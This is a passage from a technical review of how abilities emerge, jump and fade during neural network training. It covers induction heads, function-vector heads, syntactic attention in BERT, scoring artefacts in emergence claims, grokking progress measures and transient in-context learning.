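The evidence for abruptness is also weaker in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, which gives about 50 checkpoints in the window between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They saved the larger models only each time the number of steps had doubled, which gives at most one. The larger models changed somewhere around the window, but there are too few checkpoints to tell how quickly.

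In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested the two-part description on other two-layer models. Replacing a previous-token head's attention with exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of that head's effect on the loss. A simple version of the matching rule preserved only about 65% of the induction head's effect, and letting it match two tokens instead of one added another 10 percentage points, so even in very small models, induction heads do more than the simple rule describes.

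### Other heads that do few-shot learning

In-context learning can also mean, more narrowly, few-shot learning, in which the prompt shows several solved examples of a task and the model must solve another. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that few-shot learning depends mainly on a different group of attention heads, which they call function-vector heads. The average output of these heads over many prompts encodes the task. Inserting this average into a prompt with scrambled answers helps the model answer correctly.

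Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, as long as the strongest function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly. But on Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as models grew.

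Induction heads and function-vector heads also develop differently. In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores climbed gradually from about step 16,000 until the end of training. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, then kept rising slowly.

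The disagreement may be partly about what counts as an induction head. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences using made-up labels such as "foo" and "bar". About 20 heads write the class of each example sentence into the position of its label. About 90 heads in higher layers then compare those classes with the class of the new sentence and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao describe these 90 as induction heads that match classes. Yin and Steinhardt measured induction on repeated random tokens, a test on which such heads might score poorly.

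### Why the parts form together

A previous-token head does little to lower the loss until another head uses its output, and an induction head can't find its match without that output. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the sudden appearance of induction heads this mutual dependence explains.

In one experiment, two-layer transformers trained on sequences that show two handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by one of the characters again. The model must give that character's label. Labels are reassigned at random in each sequence, so the answer has to come from the prompt. At first, the model learned only to split its probability between the two labels in the prompt. This made it 50% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. After a plateau, induction heads formed and accuracy rose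 to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues then "clamped" parts of the circuit, which means that they fixed the output of those parts at the ideal value from the first step and let the rest train normally. They used a network with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped parts | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar |
| The whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
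| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly exponential, with almost no plateau |
| First layer and matching | Smooth exponential, with no plateau |

When the network had to learn only matching or only copying, it made progress from the start. The plateau came from having to learn several parts at once. Singh and colleagues compare this to fitting a product of three vectors, which is delayed in the same way as the products of weights described earlier. Copying matters more here than researchers had assumed; most earlier explanations concentrated on the previous-token head and the matching step.

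A change in the data can slow the learning of one part without affecting another. More kinds of characters made matching harder to learn, and more labels made copying harder. Each change delayed the transition in the full network, so the loss curve alone would not show which part caused the delay.

Singh and colleagues also found that removing one head at a time can make an important head look unimportant. Their full network formed several induction heads, and it was about 98% accurate both without the strongest head and with only that head. Any one of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, but a network with all eight learned it sooner.

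This is the clearest causal account of why an induction circuit forms abruptly, but it comes from small networks trained on one artificial task. In-context learning can also fade in such tasks if training continues.

### Syntactic attention in masked language models

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) changed BERT's attention while pretraining it on real text. BERT is a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to attend from one word to a grammatically related one, such as from a verb to its object. Chen and colleagues scored this syntactic attention by how often the most-attended word was the grammatically correct one, using the best head for each type of relation.

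In all three of their seeds, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. Grammatical skill, measured by the BLiMP test, rose soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. BLiMP contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model should prefer the correct sentence in each pair. For instance, it should rate "These patients do respect themselves" above the same sentence ending in "himself".

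To see whether the attention pattern matters for grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

L = L_BERT + λ × (total attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the results were:

| Syntactic attention | Loss | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
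| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

With the penalty in place throughout training, neither syntactic attention nor grammatical accuracy jumped as it usually does. Final accuracy was lower but still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so these models learned much of the grammar some other way. Rewarding syntactic attention made it appear earlier but did not improve grammar, and the loss ended up much worse. In a separate set of 25 BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. Syntactic attention therefore seems to be part of how models usually learn grammar, but a poor measure of how well a model has learned it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also have disturbed related parts of the network.

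Lifting the penalty after 3,000 steps made the jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger, while keeping it much longer prevented the jump. Models did worst when the penalty ended at around step 6,000, in the middle of a different transition, apparently towards using more distant context. The small benefit of a brief penalty disappeared in longer runs.

### The same skill at different times

Olsson and colleagues' models all changed in one window, and Chen and colleagues' three seeds agreed closely. Baherwani and colleagues found much less regular timing for other skills. They used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and tested four skills:

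| Skill | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | A string, then the same string without its last token | The missing token |
| Repetition in context | A text that contains "attention" and ends in a new "atten" | "tion" |
| Pattern completion | A numbered list | The next number |
| Indirect object identification | A sentence in which John gives something to Mary, cut off before her name | "Mary" |

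They count a skill as having emerged if the correct token is the model's most likely prediction at the final checkpoint. The point of emergence is the earliest training step t at which it becomes the most likely prediction:

t* = min { t : argmax p_t(y | x) = y* }

Here x is the prompt, y* is the correct token and p_t is the model's probabilities at step t. Baherwani and colleagues located this step by binary search instead of testing all 154 checkpoints. The method works only if a model keeps a skill after learning it, which they checked. They then took the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it.

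Models of the same size trained from different seeds learned a skill at widely different points in training. Some small models never learned to copy, while all ten models did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned each skill earlier on average, which can make a skill seem to emerge with scale.

The definition has a built-in cut-off, since one token must become more probable than all others. Baherwani and colleagues therefore also plotted the probability of the correct token, which stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints.

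### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one just before it. They ran the same prompt through both, then inserted the later model's attention patterns into the earlier model, one head at a time. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints.

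Many of the patterns were easy to interpret. For copying, one head went from attending nearly uniformly to attending to the previous token, and another began to attend to the token to copy. For indirect object identification, a head moved most of its attention from "John" to "Mary".

The experiment shows that the rest of the earlier model could already use the right attention pattern. It doesn't show how long that had been true, because the earlier checkpoint was at most 1,000 steps older. Patching the same patterns into much earlier checkpoints would help to find out. Baherwani and colleagues also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure the result, which makes a large effect more likely.

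Measuring emergence on single prompts is a further limitation. Emergence times differed between prompts for the same skill, so the time for one prompt doesn't show when a model masters the skill in general. In the 410-million-parameter models, two copying prompts shared an average of 6 of their 16 most important heads. This is several times the overlap expected by chance, but it ranged from 2 to 10 heads across seeds. A score averaged over many prompts would probably rise more gradually than the score on any one of them.

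### Two tasks with known attention patterns

No one can specify the correct attention pattern for ordinary text. Baherwani and colleagues therefore built two tasks in which they knew it.

In the linear-map task, each sequence begins with 16 random bits, followed by 16 output bits. Each output bit is the parity of three of the random bits, and those three stay the same throughout training. A one-layer transformer learned the task in sudden steps. In the step that Baherwani and colleagues examined most closely, the loss on one output bit fell to zero as two heads shifted their attention to that bit's inputs. The model learned the output bits in different orders with different random seeds. When they raised the attention scores of the correct inputs, the model learned the task smoothly and almost immediately.

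With 8 input bits, the model could learn any version of the task. With 16, learning was hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs. With 32, the model learned almost no version within 10,000 steps, except those where each output depended on a single input or on all of them.

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells that change step by step. A table determines each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Every sequence follows one of 256 tables, and the model has to infer which one from the earlier rows. As the rows grew from 4 to 256 cells, the loss curves changed from smooth to abrupt. At 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Raising the attention scores of the correct cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps at every length. The number of tables and colours hardly affected the plateau in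 most settings. The effect of row length agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that plateaus lengthen as the context grows.

In both tasks, models with more attention heads reached a lower loss. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches for a useful pattern independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn skills earlier, but in the models they tested, the number of heads rises with size, at least from 70 million parameters (48 heads) to 410 million (384 heads). Pythia 1B has only 128 heads, so comparing it with the 410-million-parameter model would help to separate the effect of the number of heads from that of size.

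The correct patterns in both tasks also depend only on position. Induction heads have to find tokens by their content, which may be harder or easier to learn.

### Larger models and missing checkpoints

Baherwani and colleagues studied four simple skills in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The evidence for larger models is mostly about induction heads. The Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, which go up to 6.9 billion parameters, all formed induction heads at about the same training step.

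Pythia is unusually well documented, but its saved checkpoints have a gap where attention changes sharply. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) measured how much more attention each head gives to the correct token than uniform attention would. In Pythia 1B, no head reached 50 times the uniform level at step 512, but the strongest exceeded 125 times at step 1,000. No public checkpoint exists between those steps, so the change took at most 488 steps, or about 1 billion tokens, and its shape is unknown. Later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart.

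Newer models offer less, as Xu's comparison of three models shows:

| Model | First public checkpoint (tokens) | First checkpoint studied with three strong induction heads (tokens) | Total training (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 3.0 trillion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 5.1 trillion |

OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, already had its induction heads at the first public checkpoint. The companies that train the strongest current models don't publish intermediate checkpoints.

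Xu also found that the heads that produce the skill change after it appears. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads in either the earliest or the final set of strong induction heads were in both sets. OLMoE's two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost entirely. A model can therefore keep a skill while replacing much of the circuit that produces it.

Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Xu reports a "sharp phase transition" in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text rose from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints in the study. But the model trained on 147 billion tokens between them, about half as many as in Pythia's entire training, so a steady rise over that period would look the same.

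Other evidence suggests that fast changes can also happen late in training. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) counts retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in a long prompt, in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens and then rose about 3.5-fold. The first checkpoint is at 84 billion tokens, too late to show how induction heads form, and the rest are on average 86 billion tokens apart. All the checkpoints come from one run, and according to the paper, the abruptness may depend on that run's optimizer, data mixture or learning-rate schedule. Forking the run with a different learning-rate schedule would test whether the schedule matters.

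## Whether sudden gains hide gradual progress

The choice of score, like widely spaced checkpoints, can make a gradual change look abrupt. Many benchmarks count an answer as right only once it passes some threshold, so their scores can jump even when the underlying quantities improve smoothly. This explains some jumps but not all of them, because the loss has no such threshold and some quantities inside a network do not improve smoothly.

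### How a score can create a jump

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. If the score counts only answers with all ten steps right, it equals p¹⁰:

| p | Average number of correct steps | Share of answers with all ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If a question takes ten steps and is marked correct only when every step is right, a model that gets each step right with independent probability p will score p^10 on average. As p rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the model gets an average of about two more steps right per question, and its score rises from 11% to 90%. At p = 0.5, it would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, so the test would not detect anything the model had learned up to then.

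Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparently sudden gains with model size can hide gradual progress. They were responding to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They had four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For longer answers, the share that were fully correct rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement looked smooth. A larger set of test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

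Schaeffer et al. (2023) also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in it appeared under just two scoring methods, one for picking the right option and one for matching the target text exactly. That figure would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those methods. Schaeffer et al. also deliberately produced an apparently "emergent" ability in small image-compressing networks. The networks' error fell smoothly as their size increased, but the number of images they reconstructed to within a fixed error jumped.

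Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported cases of emergence are artefacts, not that real emergence is impossible. Results from four models also can't establish that a curve is smooth between those sizes, especially when the largest model is 26 times the size of the second largest. Still, the arithmetic of the score applies equally to checkpoints from one run.

How much an all-correct score sharpens a curve depends on how p improves. If p rises linearly from 0 to 1 during training, it goes from 0.1 to 0.9 over 80% of the run. The ten-step score covers the same range in about 20% of the run, and a hundred-step score in about 2%. If p instead rises quickly at first and then levels off, the score mainly rises later, not more sharply.

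A toy model by Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, has this second shape. A composed ability needs n basic abilities, and the network has a fixed chance q of acquiring each missing one at every step. The probability that it has all of them by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − q)ᵗ)ⁿ

For q = 0.01, this gives:

| Basic abilities needed | Step at which P reaches 10% | Step at which P reaches 90% | Length of the climb |
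|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 229 | 219 |
| 10 | 157 | 454 | 296 |
| 1,000 | 604 | 911 | 307 |

Okawa and colleagues describe the curves as sharper for larger n. The rise itself takes slightly longer as n grows, so the curves are sharper only relative to the delay before the rise.

The main experiment tracked diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, during training. The training images showed shapes that varied in form, size and colour, but none showed a small blue triangle, which the models were tested on drawing. Three classifiers scored the drawings by assigning probabilities to the correct form, size and colour. The product of these probabilities rose suddenly at around epoch 40, while their sum rose smoothly.

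The results for each property suggest that the jump in the multiplicative score is not a scoring artefact, though it looks like one. The models learned rough shapes and sizes by epoch 4 but did not reliably change the colour until late in training. When two of three factors are already near 1, their product follows the third, so much of the jump came from colour. Averaging made the jump look smaller by mixing colour with two properties that had hardly changed. Okawa and colleagues call the smooth progress of the additive score deceptive.

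### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

Scoring thresholds can't explain the sudden drops in loss described earlier, and some sudden benchmark gains also remain when the results are rescored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, across intermediate checkpoints, accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval (multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, respectively) began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the correct choice and in the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer. But the curves are plotted against pretraining loss, which falls very slowly late in training, so an improvement spread over many steps can look steep.

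The same change can also look sudden on one continuous score and gradual on another. Suppose the probability of the correct token rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001, then to 0.01 and then to 1, at equal intervals. The probability looks flat until the last interval, while the loss falls in equal steps from 13.8 to 9.2, 4.6 and 0. The jumps in token probability that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia are therefore real changes in what the models would output, but the logarithm of that probability could have been rising steadily beforehand.

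### Progress under a flat loss

When the loss itself is flat, the sceptic needs some other quantity that improves smoothly. Researchers call such a quantity a progress measure.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, looked for gradual progress in networks learning the parity of a few relevant inputs among many. Most of the networks performed at chance for a long time before their error dropped rapidly. One possible explanation is that training noise moves the weights at random until they happen to reach the solution.

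Their experiments provide evidence against random search. A random search is as likely to succeed at the first attempt as at any later one, yet in a million trials no network succeeded near the start. Runs from the same initial weights took similar times to succeed even when trained on different examples. Making the network much wider eventually stopped speeding up learning, although a random search should get faster with every extra neuron that takes part.

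What moves the network forward is a small difference between gradients. Let f be the function that records whether a neuron is active, let f̂(T) be the correlation of f with the product of the inputs in a set T, and let S be the set of relevant inputs. The average gradient for a relevant input i depends on f̂(S without i), and for an irrelevant input j on f̂(S with j added). The Fourier gap is the margin γ by which the first exceeds the second in size:

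|f̂(S without i)| ≥ |f̂(S with j)| + γ

For a neuron whose weights all start equal, γ is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), where n is the number of inputs and k is the number of relevant ones. With 50 inputs, three of them relevant, γ is about 0.02, up to a constant factor. The relevant weights therefore receive a slightly different gradient from the irrelevant ones, starting at the first step. Barak and colleagues found gaps of roughly the predicted size in ordinary networks, and the gaps tended to grow during training.

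Their other progress measure is simpler, the largest change in any weight since initialization:

ρ = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|

It rose gradually while the error stayed flat, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on noise.

Gradual progress can speed up over time. Barak and colleagues also analysed an idealized network that multiplies k weighted sums, each over its own group of inputs. For k = 3, each relevant weight follows dw/dt = w², the equation that governs products of three weights. Under this equation, a weight reaches twice its initial value halfway to the time at which it diverges, and four times its initial value three quarters of the way there. They prove that for k ≥ 3, the share of training time left once the error falls below 49% shrinks towards zero as the groups get larger.

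Modular addition gives a more detailed picture, because Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a trained network does it. Their one-layer transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo 113 after training on 30% of all pairs. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. Its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms

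cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which are all largest when c is the right answer. The network used only five values of k, its key frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues then defined two measures and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The restricted loss is the loss with only the key-frequency terms and a constant kept in the network's output, so it falls when the general solution works by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with the key frequencies removed, and it rises when the network stops relying on memorized answers.

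| Phase | Epochs | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general solution grew for 8,000 epochs before it showed in the held-out loss. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, then suddenly removed the memorized solution. Some internal quantities also changed quickly. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation but sharply during cleanup.

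Accuracy on unseen data can rise while training loss stays nearly flat. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31 and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a window they fixed before starting the runs. During that window, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks got every training pair right, while held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90%.

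At each checkpoint they also fitted a new output layer to the network's hidden features, using only the training pairs. This refitted layer reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network did, so the features could support that accuracy long before the network's own output layer used them well. The training method affects this result because its steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is, which keeps the weights moving when the loss is flat. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports a similar separation with this kind of update, and experimenters could switch the separation on and off by freezing the later layers.

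### Jumps under a smooth loss

A smooth curve can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, each over 200 steps, at times spread evenly over 100,000 steps. On average it is learning two skills at any moment, and each accounts for 0.1% of the total gain. The average loss falls in almost a straight line even though the model learns each skill quickly.

Averaging over seeds also makes sudden jumps look gradual. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), some jumps persist as a split between runs that have the ability and runs that don't. The mean over seeds then rises gradually as the share of runs with the ability grows.

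Researchers can plot a separate curve for any skill they already have in mind. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a three-step method meant to find skills that nobody has specified in advance.

1. **Choose directions.** The weights form a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. At regular intervals, POLCA finds the direction in which the loss surface curves most, leaving out directions it already has. It later discards directions along which movement raised the average loss over the whole run, since these mostly reflect oscillation.

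2. **Split each example's loss change.** Between two checkpoints, the change in the loss on example x due to movement along direction b is approximately (b·∇L(x)) × (b·Δw), plus a correction for curvature. Here Δw is the change in the weights. If the weights move 0.02 along b and the example's loss falls by 3 per unit of movement, b's share is −0.06. Adding up these shares over training gives one curve per example and direction.

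3. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction, a clustering algorithm groups examples whose curves have similar shapes and leaves out those that fit nowhere. The researchers then check what the examples in a group have in common.

An example can belong to different groups in different directions. This matters because predicting a single token may require several skills that the model learns at different times.

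Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that adds two three-digit numbers. Its output tokens differ in two known ways, by digit position and by whether a 1 is carried into the digit. Clustering ordinary loss curves largely recovered digit position but not carrying.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in any cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
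|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Loss split among single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A hidden breakthrough here means that the curves in a cluster accelerate most, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has flattened.

POLCA could draw its best cluster from up to 50 directions, while ordinary loss gave only one set of clusters, so comparing only the best clusters is biased towards POLCA. But its second- and third-best clusters were also more than 90% carries, so the best result was probably not luck. The 35.5% figure depends heavily on which directions are used. With random directions, the best cluster was still 90% carries, but only 3.1% of clusters had a hidden breakthrough.

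For English, they trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of 30 directions, 26 remained after filtering, and 22 of these had at least one cluster that fit a simple grammatical label. One cluster contained places where the model should predict "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its curve moved in the opposite direction from the curve for a cluster of similar-looking phrases, such as items in lists. Clustering ordinary loss curves revealed breakthroughs only very early in training.

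The English result is weaker evidence than the arithmetic one. English has no list of correct skills to compare the clusters with, and a cluster could get a simple label partly because some word classes are very common. Both models are also small, and the method needs frequent checkpoints.

A hidden breakthrough need not be a sudden gain in ability, because loss can fall quickly along one direction while rising along another, leaving the model's predictions almost unchanged. Even when Kangaslahti and colleagues separated the tokens that involve carrying, the ordinary loss curves for those tokens did not stand out clearly. POLCA therefore gives good evidence of abrupt changes along particular directions during training, but weaker evidence that the model suddenly improved at carrying.

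### Behaviour, mechanism and weights

Whether a network learned something gradually or abruptly depends on which quantity is being measured. Researchers who report a jump may mean any of three things.

A model's behaviour jumps when its outputs on a task change within a short stretch of training, and a claim that this happened should name the score that changed. A model's failure to show a behaviour is weak evidence about its internal state. For example, *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) describes an internal signal related to two-step questions when the model answered only 2.5% of new ones correctly, though the signal only narrowly exceeded a threshold set in advance.

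**The mechanism jumps** when the circuit that produces the behaviour forms quickly. In modular addition, the circuit formed slowly, but the behaviour still jumped. Induction heads can also develop gradually. Barez and colleagues point out that in controlled experiments, many heads slowly become more induction-like and together cause the sharp change in the loss, so there may be no single head that jumped.

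Each training step moves the weights only a short way, so they can jump only in the loose sense of starting to move much faster or in a new direction. POLCA comes closest to testing whether this happens, although it measures the movement's effect on the loss and not the movement itself.

Hindsight also makes gradual progress easier to find. Nanda and colleagues could compute the restricted loss at epoch 5,000 only because they had read the key frequencies from the finished network. Many quantities that compare a checkpoint with the final network will rise during training, so a smooth rise is weak evidence of gradual progress unless the quantity also tracks something causal. The restricted loss meets this condition fairly well, because removing the key frequencies from the trained network destroys its performance. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers derive nearly all such measures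 by working backwards from a completed mechanism. Nanda and colleagues also say they cannot predict when the transition will happen.

Tracking the largest weight change and refitting the output layer don't require the finished network. Both can reveal progress while the curve is flat, but neither predicts when the transition will happen.

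## Abilities that appear during training and then fade

A network can lose an ability during training even though the data stays the same and its loss keeps falling. The best-studied case is in-context learning in small transformers. When a model can solve a task either from the prompt or from associations stored in its weights, it often first learns to use the prompt and later stops doing so.

### Labels from the context or from the weights

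In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows eight images with labels, then a ninth image whose label the model must predict. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the model can find a match and copy its label (in-context learning). Each of the 1,600 characters also keeps the same label throughout training, so the model can memorize the labels instead (in-weights learning).

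In-context learning and in-weights learning both give the right answer on training sequences, so each needs a separate test. In the test for in-context learning, the context shows two characters randomly relabelled 0 and 1, so memorized labels are useless and guessing is right 50% of the time. In the test for in-weights learning, the context contains no image of the queried character.

Earlier experiments with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy had peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, while in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. The model didn't need to memorize labels, because every training context contained the answer. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention never matches images perfectly, since softmax always leaves some weight on the wrong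 ones, so the model can eventually reach a slightly lower loss by memorizing labels.

Training on more characters raised the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Making some characters moderately more common than others delayed the peak and also slowed the decline, but in-context learning never appeared when the imbalance was extreme. Network depth had no consistent effect.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, stopped the decline in in-context learning for as long as the runs lasted, suggesting that the in-context solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one. The regularized models learned few labels in their weights. Too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Singh and colleagues call this fading the opposite of grokking, since a general solution gives way to a memorized one.

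### Two strategies that share a circuit

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks showed the same rise and fall. It trained on 12,800 characters, with two labelled images in each context. Four tests showed which strategy it was using:

| Test | Context | What it measures |
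|---|---|---|
| In-context | The queried character and another, relabelled 0 and 1 | Copying the label of the matching image |
| In-weights | Neither the queried character nor its label | Recalling the label from the weights alone |
| Hybrid | The correct label, attached to a different character | Recognizing the correct label among those shown |
| Flip | The queried character and another, with their usual labels swapped | 1 for pure in-context learning, 0 for the hybrid |

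The final model barely beat chance on the in-weights test but scored 98.7% on the hybrid test, where guessing between the two labels would score 50%. It had learned which label belongs to which character but could use this only when the label appeared in the context. The paper calls this "context-constrained in-weights learning".

The flip score rose and then fell to zero. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, or roughly steps 94,000 to 625,000.

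The two strategies use nearly the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. First-layer heads attend to the previous token during in-context learning, as in the induction circuit described earlier, but to their own position in the hybrid strategy. When the researchers put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost as before, except during the initial plateau. The change of strategy therefore happened mainly in the first layer.

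Sharing second-layer weights with the hybrid strategy also helps in-context learning to appear. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau, but a network given second-layer weights from a finished hybrid model learned quickly. Those weights might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the experiment with weights from a model trained only on hybrid data. Weights saved after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences still helped, but weights saved earlier or later did not. Once a model had fully learned the hybrid strategy, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed both.

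A small mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall. It extends the product of three vectors that earlier work used to explain the induction plateau:

L = (‖a\*b\*c\* − abc‖² + μ) × ‖d\*b\*c\* − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Here the products are tensor products and the stars mark target values. In-context learning needs a, b and c, and the hybrid needs d, b and c, so progress on b and c helps both. The vector d has more dimensions and takes longer to learn. If μ is zero, learning a, b and c brings the loss to zero. If μ is positive, some loss remains until the network learns d, and the last term then pushes a back to zero.

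Competition is built into this model, so reproducing the curve is weak evidence for it. The role of μ suggested a better test. If in-context learning fades because its matches are imperfect, making them perfect should preserve it. The researchers made the matching image in the context identical to the queried one, and in-context learning persisted. With the same change, it also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model, although fading there is so slow that it was incomplete even in the normal run.

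### General solutions that give way to specialized ones

Other experiments limit the number of different tasks in the training data. The model can then learn either a general method or one that relies on the particular tasks it has seen.

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a model on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. They described its predictions as a weighted mixture of four algorithms. Each algorithm counts either single tokens or pairs, and uses the counts either to estimate the chain from the prompt or to find the best-fitting training chains. With 64 chains, the model moved from estimating with single tokens to estimating with pairs. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted to using pairs to find matching training chains, which gives a lower training loss but fails on new chains. The researchers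 fitted the mixture only on training chains, yet it predicted when performance on new chains would get worse.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer prompts made of pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the eight coordinates of x plus noise. Each set of weights defines a task, and training used M tasks. The general solution is ridge regression, which fits weights to the prompt while penalizing large ones. The specialized solution averages the M training tasks, giving more influence to those that fit the prompt better.

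| Number of training tasks | Behaviour on new tasks |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | Approaches ridge regression, then gets worse as the model specializes |
| 182 and 256 | Gets partly worse and ends between the two solutions |
| 362 or more | Approaches ridge regression and stays there |

Carroll and colleagues explain this with the balance of loss and complexity that governs the Bayesian posterior in the toy model of superposition. If the specialized solution has a loss lower by ΔL and a local learning coefficient higher by Δλ, the posterior favours ridge regression until

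n / log n > Δλ / ΔL

where n is the number of examples. With Δλ = 50 and ΔL = 0.01, the switch comes at about 55,000 examples. Halving the loss advantage moves it to about 117,000. More tasks bring the two solutions closer in loss and should make the specialized one more complex, so both changes delay the switch.

The estimated complexity of the specialized solution did rise with the number of tasks, M, and it overtook that of ridge regression at about the value of M where fading began. But it stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. Their formula also implies that the specialized solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did.

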